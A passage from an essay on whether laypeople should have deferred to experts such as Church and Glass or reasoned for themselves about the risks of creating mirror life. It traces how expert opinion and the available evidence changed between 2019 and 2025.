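Deferring to experts would have been most misleading in 2023. Few people were better qualified than Church and Glass, and both then disagreed with the view they now hold. In 2025 Glass told Nature that "pretty much everyone" agreed that creating mirror life was a very bad idea, only six years after everybody had thought it was cool. Nobody had completed a thorough analysis of the risks when experts held that earlier view. A layperson who asked whether such an analysis existed, and not just what experts thought, would have had a reason to suspend judgement.

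Reasoning alone would not necessarily have done better. The essential argument had been in print since 1992, but a reader who found it would have had little idea whether bacteria could live on nutrients without handedness, and might just as easily have been persuaded by Church's book. Someone reasoning for herself in early 2025 would have learned much more from the warning, but would probably have trusted it too much, because the most detailed account available was the signatories' own 299-page report. The experiments and objections that would have lowered her estimate of the risk became easier to find only as critics and immunologists responded.
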